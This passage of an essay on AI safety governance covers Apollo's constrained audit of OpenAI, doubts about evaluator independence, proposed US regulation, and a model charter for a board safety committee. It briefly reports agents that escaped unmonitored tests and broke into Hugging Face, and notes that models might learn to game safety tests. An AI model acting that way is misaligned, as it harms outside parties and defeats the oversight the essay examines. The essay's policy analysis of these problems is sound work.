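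Critics think OpenAI has fallen well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about management would probably give up at that point. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

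Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this freedom to explain the limits on its work as essential. Apollo soon used it when its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained in early December that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Outside researchers quoted in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) think the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite conclusion.

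An independent committee is well placed to settle this kind of dispute because it could read the agreement, ask both sides how they had understood it, and order the company to provide the access. It is not publicly known whether the committee has been asked to do this.

A deeper objection is that evaluators depend on the company they evaluate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR is also too small, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. METR's disagreement over the early-warning threshold suggests that its staff can still contradict Anthropic. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic could presumably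 dismiss METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators can verify a claim only if it is precise enough to be true or false, and that companies don't yet make such claims about losing control of AI. There are no settled ways to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and training may only teach models to do well on the existing tests. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that more people can argue over what it means. A safety committee has the same problem, because its members may be unable to judge the risk even from a complete and honest report.

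### Should a company decide at all?

Even with auditors, staff and honest evaluators, a committee is still part of the organisation that profits from the model. For this reason, Jackson calls it "negligent and naive" to rely on any private company to make the release decision, and wants governments to make it instead.

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three major bills, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on releases, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make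 developers liable for harm their models unintentionally cause to others.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill for a weaker form of government control. Under the draft, which leaked in October, the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has said it will rewrite that wording. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and doubted that passing it would be better than passing nothing.

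The companies don't claim they should decide everything alone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, proposes shared safety standards for the industry. But each developer would still make the decisions about its own models, so Jackson's objection would still apply.

One reply to Jackson is that governments have their own bad reasons for holding back or approving a model. OpenAI has already objected to the delay the Trump administration requested in June, and an official could also block a model because its maker had annoyed the president. Courts and published criteria would reduce this danger, but Cotra points out that nobody has good criteria yet.

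Timing is another problem. A regulator that only approves releases would not have stopped the Hugging Face breach. Evaluators stationed inside the company might have noticed something, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the directors are the only people outside management who can stop a dangerous experiment.

These replies make a good case for keeping committees, but they don't rebut Jackson's main argument. The public bears much of the risk from a model like Astra but has no vote on OpenAI's committee. It seems justified to require government approval for the most dangerous releases and make a committee responsible for what happens earlier, inside the company. Schuett similarly wants developers to adopt internal audit now and expects regulation to be necessary eventually, because companies shouldn't "grade their own homework".

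### A model charter

The charter below is for a committee that already has a right of approval, as OpenAI's does. Its numbers are only suggestions. A board could adopt most of it within weeks, but the clause on removing members would be safer in an agreement with an attorney general, because a board can rewrite its own charter.

| Clause | The failure it answers |
|---|---|
| 1. The committee's authority covers training, testing, internal use, release and withdrawal. | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face using a model that it never meant to release. |
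| 2. After a serious security incident, the company may not restart the affected tests or training without the committee's written consent. | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and the agents attacked Hugging Face three days later. |
| 3. Before each major release, members receive the safety staff's original recommendation, and management's reasons if it disagrees, at least ten working days in advance. | BP's directors relied on limited data and lacked the experience to see what was missing. |
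| 4. The committee appoints and dismisses the head of internal audit, who checks each quarter which systems and tests the company monitors. | OpenAI's monitors did not run on the tests from which the agents escaped. |
| 5. Any employee or outside evaluator may contact the committee without telling management. The committee reviews the dismissal of anyone who has done so in the past year. | Blue Bell's managers had alarming test results that apparently never reached the board. |
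| 6. The committee has at least ten staff, its own lawyers and a budget fixed a year ahead. | OpenAI's committee oversees thousands of employees part-time, with no known staff. |
| 7. Members include experts in each main category of risk. They may not hold a personal stake in the company's suppliers or customers. | Neither member of Pike River's safety committee knew underground coal mining; D'Angelo reportedly holds equity in Cerebras. |
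| 8. The committee meets at least monthly. | Pike River's committee had not met for 13 months when the mine exploded. |
| 9. The board may remove a member only for misconduct or incapacity, after 30 days' notice to the attorney general. | Six OpenAI Foundation directors outside the committee could outvote its five members. |
| 10. The committee records its decisions and reasons when it makes them. Within 90 days of a release, it publishes the length of any delay it required and what changed. | Kolter disclosed two formal delays only in court, and nobody outside knows which models they concerned. |
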